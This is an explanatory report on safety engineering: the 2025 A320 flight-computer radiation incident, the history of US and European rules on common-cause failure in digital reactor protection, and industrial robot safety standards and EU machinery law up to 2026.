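On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from the crew. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft might need changes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator aileron computers (ELACs) before the next passenger flight. EASA named a malfunctioning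 ELAC as a possible contributor to the pitch-down and warned that, at worst, an unwanted elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

Most of the aircraft needed only the previous version of the ELAC software, which took a few hours to install. Some older ones needed new hardware. Within three days, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

Radiation can change a stored bit in a computer, and the command and monitor sides exist to catch random faults of this kind. Airbus's announcement did not explain why they had not caught this one. Some specialists doubted that the Sun was responsible, since solar activity was unremarkable that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from further away. The three SECs did not help because they take over only after an ELAC disconnects. The A320's two kinds of computer protect well against losing control of the elevators,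 but a faulty ELAC can keep sending wrong orders until it detects its own error.

The early evidence suggests a mistake in applying the rule. If EASA's worst case was realistic, one corrupted value could have led to a catastrophe, which the rule already prohibited. Regulators knew that radiation could affect aircraft computers. The weakness had probably arrived with a software update, since going back to the previous version was an accepted remedy. The FAA's guidance allows the assessment of a modification to be as short as a statement that the existing safety analysis still applies. That is reasonable for a change that does not affect fault detection, but an update to a flight computer can weaken protection that the original analysis relied on.

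## Digital reactor protection, 1993 to 2026

A reactor protection system has a simpler job than a flight computer, because dropping the control rods and starting the cooling pumps is nearly always safe. Equipment much simpler than a computer can do both. Nuclear regulators could therefore ask for a second means of protection that has little in common with the first. Regulators and the industry still disagree about how different the second must be and when a plant can do without it.

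### The four points of 1993

The redundant channels of a digital protection system usually run the same program. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the usual testing can miss a design defect that an unusual plant condition later triggers in every channel at once. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) gives the examples of a processor locking up silently and a program running out of time before it has dealt with every safety function.

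In the early 1990s, NRC staff also saw a danger in using similar computers to control the plant, trip the reactor and start emergency cooling. One programming error could defeat several layers of defence at once.

In April 1993 the staff proposed a policy on this in a paper numbered SECY-93-087. The Commission, the small body that heads the agency, approved a modified version on 21 July in a memorandum known as SRM-SECY-93-087. NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* lists four points:

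1. The applicant must assess whether the design has enough layers of defence, and enough diversity, to withstand common-cause failures.
2. The applicant must assume each such failure during each event in the plant's accident analysis, and show that the design still copes.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform that function or another one that deals with the event. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it. Ordinary plant equipment will do if its quality is good enough.
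4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and different from them, so that operators can start the critical safety functions themselves.

If a plant loses its feedwater while all four channels of the protection system are frozen, the equipment required by the 1984 rule may be enough, since it trips the turbine and starts auxiliary feedwater without the main protection system. A broken pipe needs different equipment. With a small leak, operators may have time to start the emergency pumps by hand, but a large break can empty the core too quickly. The fuller wording of the policy, which the National Academies reproduced in 1997, allows manual action only if operators have the time and information to take it, so a fast accident needs an automatic backup.

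The Commission relaxed the staff's proposal in two ways. It let applicants use best-estimate methods, which replace the pessimistic assumptions of an ordinary accident analysis with realistic ones, and it dropped the requirement that the controls in point 4 be safety grade. It allowed best-estimate methods because it classed these failures as "beyond design-basis", a category for events that regulators judge too unlikely to design for fully. That classification is a judgement, because the NRC accepts that ordinary design analysis cannot predict how likely the failures are.

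A diverse backup can also fail without anyone noticing. On 13 March 1993, a technician at Maine Yankee who had too little training on the equipment rebooted a control processor to clear some alarms. The reboot disabled the plant's diverse scram system, which ran on a non-safety-grade digital system. An engineer discovered this the next day, and the plant had restored the scram system by 16 March (NRC, 1993).

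The Academies' committee advised the NRC to keep treating common-cause software failure as credible. It warned against relying on different programming languages, teams or suppliers when both programs meet the same requirements. It preferred functional diversity, such as one system that trips the reactor on pressure and another on neutron level. This advice fits Knight and Leveson's finding that programmers working independently made the same mistakes.

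### What IEEE 603 requires

The 1993 policy deals with mistakes that several channels share. IEEE 603, which replaced IEEE 279, contains the rules for keeping the channels apart. It covers the protection system and the equipment that then shuts down and cools the reactor. Applicants for new American reactors have had to meet its 1991 edition since May 1999.

The standard requires independence in three directions:

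| Independence from | What the designer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other redundant parts | The safety function survives any accident that requires it | A fire in one cabinet leaves the other channels working |
| The accident itself | Equipment that deals with an accident can withstand its effects | A sensor needed after a steam leak works in hot steam |
| Other systems | No credible failure elsewhere stops the safety system | A short circuit in the plant computer cannot reach a trip channel |

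Equipment that serves both safety and ordinary functions counts as safety equipment, as does any isolation device between the safety and ordinary sides. No credible fault on the ordinary side of that device may prevent the safety side from performing its function. The standard also keeps IEEE 279's rule on shared sensors.

An optical cable stops a fault voltage but carries wrong data perfectly well. Interim NRC guidance of 2007, revised in 2009, therefore set out how safety computers should communicate:

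- A safety channel should not need information from outside its own division to do its job, apart from the votes that channels exchange.
- A separate processor should handle messages and exchange data with the safety processor only through shared memory.
- The safety processor should never wait for a reply or accept an interrupt from outside.
- Messages should have a fixed format and sequence, so that the receiver can reject anything unexpected.
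- A physical disconnection or switch should prevent anyone from changing the safety software while the channel is in service.

Without the third rule, a safety processor could keep waiting for an acknowledgement from a crashed plant computer instead of tripping the reactor. A network failure at Browns Ferry unit 3 in August 2006 showed that this kind of problem can occur, although it involved only ordinary controls. Excessive traffic on the plant network made the controllers of both recirculation pumps stop responding, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

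The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, has argued that a link needs no analysis if data flows only from the safety system to the ordinary one through proper electrical isolation. The ordinary system then cannot affect the safety system. NRC staff disagreed in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, because shared information can itself cause failures. A one-way link protects well against interference, but a false reading, like that of the stuck water-level sensor, can still cause errors in both systems.

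### Sizewell B and the EPR

Britain required more than the American policy did. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, began operating in 1995 with two protection systems. The primary system has four computer-based channels and roughly 100,000 lines of software. The secondary system uses Laddics, magnetic logic devices already used in British gas-cooled reactors, and has no computers. Either system can trip the reactor, and the secondary covers the more frequent types of fault.

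The designers aimed for a primary system that would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If it were the only protection, a disturbance that happened once a year would go unprotected about once in 10,000 years. If a second system failed once in 1,000 demands for unrelated reasons, the interval would grow to 10 million years. Multiplying the two failure probabilities is easier to justify for a computer and a set of magnetic cores than for two programs, because a programming error cannot affect the cores. Both systems could still fail if an engineer misjudged which plant conditions are dangerous.

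Analysts still scrutinized the first system even though there was a second. Besides running the long test described earlier, they checked the source code mathematically against its specification. They also compared the code with the contents of the memory chips, in case the compiler had introduced an error.

The EPR, a large reactor by the French company Areva, used computers much more widely. One digital platform ran the protection system, and another ran most of the normal controls and some safety functions. By 2009, Finland was building an EPR at Olkiluoto, France was building one at Flamanville, and Britain was assessing the design. On 2 November that year, the three countries' regulators issued a joint statement. They objected to the "complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems and said that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence.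 They reasoned that if a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, the two should not fail together.

The three countries accepted different solutions. For Britain, the designers added a non-computerised safety system and independent safety-grade controls, lowered the reliability they claimed for the computers, and stopped less important systems from sending network data to the protection system. Finland also required a hardwired backup, and its regulator did not approve the overall architecture until 2014. In France, EDF, the owner, put some essential functions on both computer platforms instead of adding a non-computerised system, and the regulator accepted this in 2012.

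The French solution protects against a fault in one platform but relies on the two platforms not sharing a mistake. The British and Finnish solution requires more equipment but relies less on software. No operating record is long enough to show whether the difference matters, since a protection system that fails less than once in 10,000 demands would probably never fail during the lifetimes of a few reactors.

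### Shared power and shared water

Even a magnetic system needs electricity to indicate its state, and emergency pumps need a lot of it. In two accidents, redundant equipment stopped working because it lost the services it depended on.

On 25 July 2006, a switching error in the grid station outside Forsmark 1, a Swedish boiling water reactor, caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the grid, and the voltage inside it jumped to about 120 per cent of normal. The reactor shut down as designed. The plant had four separate trains of emergency power, each with a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply for instruments and controls, and any two were enough to cool the core.

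The surge reached all four battery-backed supplies, and two of them shut down. The diesels in those trains started but could not connect to the pumps because their controls drew power from the supplies that had shut down. Many control room displays also went dark. The other two trains kept the core covered, and after about 22 minutes the operators connected the remaining diesels by hand.

The plant nominally had twice the emergency power it needed, but all four battery-backed supplies were of the same design, and the two that survived were exposed to almost the same surge as the two that failed. Small differences between them probably determined how many failed. Each diesel depended on equipment that the original fault could disable, so the second defence against losing the grid was not independent of the first. The controls in point 4 of the American policy are vulnerable to the same kind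 of fault, because operators can do little with manual switches if the displays have no power.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the shared cause of failure was flooding. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant's assessment had allowed for a wave of about 6 metres.

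The plant had thirteen emergency diesel generators for six reactors, and only one could still supply power after the flood. Most were in basements. Three were air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps that the wave destroyed, but two of these could not supply power because the flood had reached their switchgear, which distributed it. The designers had varied how the diesels were cooled but left the switchgear exposed to the same flood. Batteries also failed, and three reactor cores melted.

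The loss of battery power also exposed a limit of fail-safe design, which is that the safe response to one fault can be dangerous in another. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps. Its leak detectors were designed to signal the valves to close on losing power, in case a pipe had burst. When the batteries flooded, the detectors sent that signal, and the reactor lost the condenser's cooling while its core was hot and had no other cooling.

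The redundant equipment at both plants met the single-failure rule because the analysts had not treated the shared event as one failure. At Forsmark, they overlooked how a surge would travel. At Fukushima, they assumed too small a tsunami, although the owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to store portable pumps and generators where a disaster that disabled the installed equipment would be less likely to reach them.

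### Risk arguments in place of diversity

In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the Commission to relax the 1993 policy. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) acknowledged that the policy had worked, but argued that methods for designing digital systems and calculating risk had matured. The policy required a plant to provide a diverse means whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function, however little that failure added to the risk. The staff wanted permission to approve a system without any diverse automatic backup if other measures were adequate.

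The Commission agreed, with changes, in a May 2023 memorandum, SRM-SECY-22-0076. The table compares the 1993 policy with the resulting one, set out in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*.

| Point | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment | Covers the digital system | Covers the whole facility, in as much detail as the risk justifies |
| 2. Method | Best-estimate analysis of each event | Best-estimate analysis, a risk-informed approach, or both |
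| 3. Diverse means | Necessary if the failure could disable a safety function | Necessary only if the failure is risk significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate |
| 4. Manual controls | For critical safety functions | For critical safety functions chosen with regard to risk, or a different approach with a commensurate level of safety |

The change to point 4 went further than the staff had wanted. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for it, but Dorman called it impractical because operators without independent controls could not start critical functions if the digital system failed.

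The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had supported the general approach in November 2022 and stressed the need for manual backups that do not depend on software. It worried that the staff's new wording left out earlier text about hardwired controls that act at the lowest level of the computer system. In 1993 the Commission had treated that text as guidance to apply case by case, and the committee wanted a clear statement that the guidance still applied.

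A risk-informed argument has to deal with a number that nobody knows, the chance that a shared software fault disables the system. Dorman wrote that experience was insufficient to estimate it with confidence. The staff's answer is a bounding assessment, in which the applicant uses a deliberately high value, often 1, and calculates how much the risk of core damage rises. In simplified form:

added core damage per year = how often the function is needed × chance of the shared failure × chance that everything else fails

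Suppose a plant needs a cooling function once in 10,000 years, and other equipment would cope without it 99 times out of 100. If the shared failure is certain, the added risk is 10⁻⁴ × 1 × 10⁻², or one in a million per year. Under general NRC guidance, an increase below that level counts as very small, so this function is a borderline case for needing a diverse backup.

The result is very different for a reactor trip. If the plant needs one about once a year, the other equipment would have to fail less than once in a million times to keep the added risk that low. So even after 2023, a plant still practically needs a diverse way to trip the reactor, and the 1984 rule requires equipment to handle a failed trip anyway.

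The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that assuming that failure is certain, on top of pessimistic assumptions about fires, could distort the results. It wanted applicants to be allowed to use justified best estimates. With a failure chance of one in 10,000 instead of 1, and other equipment that works 99 times out of 100, the figure for the trip in the example would also fall to one in a million. The NRC staff replied that existing data did not support best estimates, though reviewers may accept a conservative value below 1 if the applicant justifies it.

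Industry has a point, because a long test like the one at Sizewell B could support such a figure for a trip system. But the result applies only to the kinds of demand the testers thought of. A plant condition missing from the specification would probably be missing from the test too.

In May 2024, NRC staff published Branch Technical Position 7-19 Revision 9, the guidance for reviewing such applications, which does not bind plants. It lists three features that can expose redundant channels to a shared failure: identical requirements or designs, identical software, and hidden dependencies through shared networks or power supplies. According to the guidance, a published method for scoring diversity has never been benchmarked, so a good score is not enough on its own.

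The guidance allows an applicant to drop a shared failure from further analysis on other grounds. One example, which the staff added at the industry's suggestion, is a watchdog that does not rely on the system's software and puts the equipment into its safe state if the computer stops responding. This works like reactive fail-safety on a railway. The watchdog handles a frozen processor well but may not detect one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer.

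The staff rejected other requests. The Institute wanted reviewers to consider only failures that stop a safety function, but a shared fault can also start equipment when it isn't needed. The Institute also questioned why anyone should independently confirm that an applicant's list of hazards was correct and complete. The staff revised the wording but replied that nobody can ensure a design is completely free of common-cause failures. An applicant who offers less diversity must therefore give stronger reasons for confidence in the design.

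### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 19 December 2025 the NRC proposed to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which would be mandatory for new applicants and optional for existing plants. Unlike the 1991 edition, it has a clause on common-cause failure, 5.16. Only the clause's first sentence would be binding. It requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC would treat the rest, which describes how to do so, as guidance, because the listed methods are incomplete and leave out the flexibility of the 2023 policy.

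The edition now in force has no such clause, so this is less of a retreat than it appears. But the word "address" gives a regulator little to enforce. The detail would remain in policy and staff guidance, which the NRC can change more easily than a regulation.

A much larger proposal followed on 1 July 2026, in response to Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that it is just over 550 pages long and could save up to $1.86 billion.

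Three of its changes matter for protection systems. Applicants could depart from the General Design Criteria, including those on independence and on separating protection from control, without a formal exemption. They could also ask for alternatives to a wider range of codes and standards. Plants could use risk calculations to show that a modification is small enough to make without NRC approval. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a separate September proposal that would grade earthquake requirements according to risk. None of the main changes listed in that article directly concerns the independence of protection systems, although an earthquake is a classic shared cause of failure.

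Supporters argue that the old approach can make plants less safe. Digital equipment tests itself and is generally more reliable than ageing analogue parts, so a rule that makes replacement slow and expensive may keep worse equipment in service. A diverse backup also needs maintenance and can act when it should not. Opponents doubt that a regulator under pressure to approve reactors quickly will scrutinise them closely. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned in 2025 that the executive order would weaken independent oversight.

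The technical argument for caution is stronger than the political one. A risk calculation can include only known shared causes of failure. Forsmark, Fukushima and Salem all involved a cause that people had missed or underestimated, and a diverse system can help even when nobody has identified the cause in advance. But a diverse trip system would have made no difference at Fukushima, where the trip worked. The money for a second set of software might sometimes do more good if spent on a higher flood wall, and risk-informed rules allow that kind of comparison.

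Neither the IEEE 603 proposal nor the July overhaul appears to have become final by early December 2026. The comment period closed on 17 February for the first and on 31 August for the second. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects, was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order, so the July overhaul was still pending then. The order had set a November deadline for final rules. The IEEE 603 proposal began before the order and is separate from it.

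Guidance is changing faster than the regulations. A plant may already change its equipment without prior approval if the change meets the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. Earlier guidance led many plants to believe that they could not replace a whole reactor protection system this way. On 20 November 2026 the NRC published draft revisions that remove the language that caused this impression, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft also clarifies that a plant can use the guidance's qualitative assessment to address common-cause software failure. The comment period was still open in early December.

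If the draft takes effect, a plant operator that judges its new protection system to meet the criteria could install it without the detailed NRC review described in Branch Technical Position 7-19. NRC inspectors could still examine the decision afterwards, but the system might already be in service. The people who chose the design would also have more influence in judging whether its channels are likely to fail together.

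The NRC is also narrowing another outside check. In November it announced a rule that focuses the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It is sensible to focus a small group of experts on new designs, but a shared fault can also go unnoticed in familiar equipment, as it did in the trip breakers at Salem.

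## Industrial robots get safety-rated stops and limits, 1998 to 2026

An industrial robot arm can usually stop where it is, so it has a simpler safe state than an aircraft. But no regulator approves each robot design as the NRC does for reactors and the FAA for airliners, so robot makers depend heavily on standards. The most general is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing in 1998. It combined practices that several industries had developed separately into one method. The standard is meant to help committees write standards for their own industries and to guide designers where no such standard exists (IEC, 2026). Railway signalling and process plants have their own versions, while aviation has kept its own rules.

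### A method for any industry

The designer first lists the ways the equipment could hurt someone and estimates how often each would happen without a safety function. Suppose a machine would injure someone once every two years, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which puts it at SIL 3. For functions that act continuously or more than once a year, the SIL is based on dangerous failures per hour instead, using the same ranges as railway signalling. The SIL also determines how much redundancy the hardware needs.

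IEC 61508 allows one system to perform both safety and ordinary functions. Its makers must either treat all of its hardware and software as safety-related or show that a failure of the ordinary functions is sufficiently unlikely to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. On a shared computer, they can separate the two with partitioning, as in aviation.

If the makers of a control system do not develop it as a safety system, they cannot claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the safety system must be independent of it.

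A robot's task program tells the arm what to pick up and where to put it. Treating all of the robot's software as safety-related would mean developing each task program to the SIL of the safety functions, and factories change these programs often. Robot makers therefore usually put the safety functions in a separate safety controller or in a protected part of the main controller.

Process plants separate control and safety systems for similar reasons. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) explains that separation reduces common-cause failures, lets engineers change the control system without disturbing the safety system, and makes the safety system easier to assess and to protect from hackers. In 2017, control and safety systems increasingly shared a network, but few plants ran both on the same logic unit. The association warned that integration can lead to the same people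 building and maintaining both systems.

IEC (2010) published the second edition that April, and it is still current. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and in *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. The new edition sets levels of independence for people who check functional safety work. IEC also lists new requirements in the hardware part for common-cause failures and diagnostic functions. The edition clarifies that artificial intelligence is a class of software but leaves most of the detail to other documents.

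### One channel, a tested channel or two

Machine builders mostly design safety controls using ISO 13849-1, which sorts the controls into categories by their structure and by how they behave when something fails. The alternative, IEC 62061, applies SILs to machinery and, according to IEC (2026), includes requirements on independence when checking software.

| Category | Typical structure | Effect of a fault |
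|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the safety function |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | Can disable it, but is less likely |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | Can disable it until the next test |
| 3 | Two channels | One fault cannot disable it, but several undetected ones can |
| 4 | Two channels with more thorough checks | Neither one fault nor a build-up of faults disables it |

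The designer uses the category, the reliability of the parts, the share of faults that tests detect and the precautions against common-cause failure to determine a performance level from a to e. Level d means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2. This equals one dangerous failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running.

A single untested channel cannot reach level d because, below category 4, the standard lets a designer claim at most 100 years between dangerous failures of a channel. That is a rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just above the range for level d. A tested channel can reach level d with good parts and tests that normally run at least 100 times as often as the function has to act. However, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, required level d with category 3 for a robot's safety functions unless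 a risk assessment justified something else.

The standard's treatment of common-cause failure is less convincing. Designers score their precautions out of 100 and need 65 to pass. Diversity is worth 20 points and physical separation 15, so a design with neither can still pass if it earns every other point. The simplified calculation then assumes a beta factor of 2 per cent.

If each of two channels fails dangerously once in 20 years, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a beta of 2 per cent means that shared failures contribute 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, near the safer end of level d. With the 15 per cent that Hauge and colleagues proposed for process sensors offshore, they contribute 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves little room within level d for other dangerous failures. Conditions are usually less harsh in factories than on oil platforms, so 2 per cent may be realistic, but a checklist score is weak evidence for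 it.

### Why the emergency stop bypasses the task program

A task program can get stuck in a loop, wait for a part that never arrives or send the arm to the wrong place. If the emergency stop were an instruction in that program, the fault that made someone press the button could also keep the robot from stopping. The boiler's shared sensor created the same problem.

A typical emergency stop button has two contacts, each in its own circuit, that open when someone presses it. If either circuit opens, the safety controller stops the motors from producing torque, and springs apply the brakes. A broken wire has the same effect. None of this depends on the task program. The method suits an arm that its brakes can hold up, but not a robot that has to keep its balance.

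IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the machine, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be stop category 0 or 1, numbers that are unrelated to the categories in ISO 13849-1. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately and relies on the least equipment, but the arm may swerve as the brakes engage. A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path, but it briefly depends on the motor drives. Designers can limit that dependence with a timer in the safety controller that cuts power even if the drives do not respond.

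### Limits on speed, position and force

An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so a robot also needs safety functions that act automatically. ISO 10218 covers these in two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 edition states functional safety requirements that earlier editions only implied. It also sets different requirements for different classes of robot, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that work close to people.

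The traditional protection is a fence. Opening its gate triggers a protective stop, and closing the gate must not alone restart the robot. If a worker has to load a part every minute, cutting the power for each load wastes time. Monitored standstill keeps the motors on while the safety controller checks that the arm is not moving. If the arm moves, the controller cuts the power.

Monitored speed works similarly. While someone programs the robot by hand inside the fence, the tool may not move faster than 250 millimetres per second. The programmer also has to hold a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or clench, as a frightened person might. The safety controller calculates the tool's speed from the joint sensors and stops the arm if the tool moves too fast, regardless of the task program's commands. Position limits stop the arm in the same way if it leaves a permitted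 space.

Using two channels does not protect these limits from a wrong setting. If an arm 1 metre long turns at 1 radian per second, its tip moves at 1 metre per second. Suppose an installer fits a tool that adds half a metre and forgets to enter its length. The tip now moves at 1.5 metres per second, but both channels still calculate 1 metre per second, so their results match. A person has to measure the real speed to find the mistake.

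Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid serious injury. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for different parts of the body. For both the hand and the chest, the limit was 140 newtons if the robot could trap the person, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that for a brief impact. It also gave a formula for the highest speed at which an impact stays within the limit:

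maximum speed = F ÷ √(μ × k)

F is the permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The quantity μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part:

1/μ = 1/robot mass + 1/body mass

Under the document's model, a robot with an effective moving mass of 15 kilograms can move at up to 1.3 metres per second where it may touch someone's hand, but only 0.5 metres per second where it may touch their chest. The model treats the hand as 0.6 kilograms with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and the chest as 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The chest limit is lower because a chest moves away less easily when something hits it. Pressure limits also apply, because a small contact area concentrates the force.

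Safety-rated stops and limits don't make a robot safe if it is holding a knife. The new standards therefore use the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The assessment has to cover the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm.

### How far away a person must be

Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact altogether. Sensors measure how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

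S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In the first three terms, Sh is the distance the person moves before the robot stops, Sr is the distance the robot moves before it starts braking, and Ss is the distance it moves while braking. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

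| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot, before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot, while braking steadily | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Total | | 0.89 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement. Slowing the robot helps mainly because a slow robot stops sooner. At 0.25 metres per second with the same braking force, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the total distance falls to 0.31 metres. At the original speed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres.

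The example leaves out the last three terms. Zd and Zr allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. C allows for how far someone can reach towards the robot before the sensor detects them, and it can be larger than everything else together. For a scanner whose beam sweeps horizontally 300 millimetres above the floor, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives

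C = 1,200 − 0.4 × 300 = 1,080 mm

This raises the total from 0.89 to 1.97 metres, not counting measurement errors. The example also assumes the person walks. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the robot stopped, instead of 0.64.

### Robots that drive

ISO 10218 covers an arm mounted on a moving base, but not the dangers of driving the base around. ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020, covers driverless industrial trucks. The American R15.08 series, which began the same year, covers three types of industrial mobile robot: a bare platform, a platform with an attachment such as a conveyor, and a platform with an arm.

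Most of these machines detect people with a safety laser scanner. It sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane, usually at about shin height, and times the reflections to measure the distance to each object. If anything enters the protective field, an area the installer has defined in front of the machine, the scanner switches off two output signals and the machine brakes. The scanner does not need to recognise people, because it responds the same way to any object in the field. It also tests itself continuously and switches off the same signals if it finds a fault. To test detection under ISO 3691-4, testers use a cylinder 70 millimetres wide and 400 millimetres tall, about the size of a lower leg, and a larger one that lies on the floor.

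The scanner's field has to be longer than the truck's stopping distance. A truck that moves at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared travels 1.73 metres before it stops. At 0.5 metres per second it travels 0.18 metres. A field long enough for the higher speed would make the truck stop constantly in narrow aisles, so the truck switches between fields as its speed changes. If it measures its speed wrongly and selects the short field at 2 metres per second, it can hit someone even if the scanner works perfectly. The speed measurement is therefore part of the safety function.

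A scanner also covers only a thin slice of the space around the machine, so it can miss a tabletop, a raised fork or a person leaning over the beam. Sensors that cover a volume could close this gap. Begg (2026), in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, reported the first certification of one type, a 3D ultrasonic sensor, in June 2026.

### European law from January 2027

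In Europe, machinery makers must meet legal safety requirements before they sell a product. The present law, a 2006 directive, assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) noted that the directive set no requirements for autonomous machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the directive on 20 January 2027.

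Several of the new law's requirements resemble those in the nuclear and railway rules:

- A fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.
- The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and may only back up other safeguards, not replace them.
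- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The Regulation requires these results but does not require a separate safety system. Manufacturers can follow harmonised standards, and the EU then accepts that the product meets the requirements those standards cover. They can also show compliance in another way.

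Most makers may assess their own machines. They may also assess ordinary safety logic units and devices that detect people, if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards or official specifications. But a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must always assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body must assess that system but not the whole machine.

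The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes the many neural networks that learn during development and stay fixed afterwards. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. The narrower reading is at least as natural, since a fixed network no longer evolves, and the Regulation's other provisions mention a machine's "learning phase" and "intended evolution". The risk supports the broader reading, because a fixed network can still make a mistake that nobody found before sale. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) lists a sheet on these two categories, which may lead to a common practice. The Commission's own guide was due in the last quarter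 of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, and draft chapters appeared in October.

### The amendment of July 2026

Under the AI Act of 2024, an AI system that performs a safety function in a machine would have had to meet the requirements of both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still takes effect in January 2027.

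EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, although the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act.

Trade unions are less satisfied. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that workers must wait up to two years for safeguards, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, with no record to help the driver or a safety representative find out why.

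The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this example. From January 2027, the control system of a self-evolving machine must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. But the data are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks, so this provision gives the driver and the safety representative no right to them. Ståhl and Romani also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The July amendment bases the definition on the provider's intended purpose for the system and excludes systems meant solely to assist the user. An emergency brake seems clearly to qualify as a safety component, but a company that sold it as driver assistance might argue otherwise.

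### American workplaces and voluntary standards

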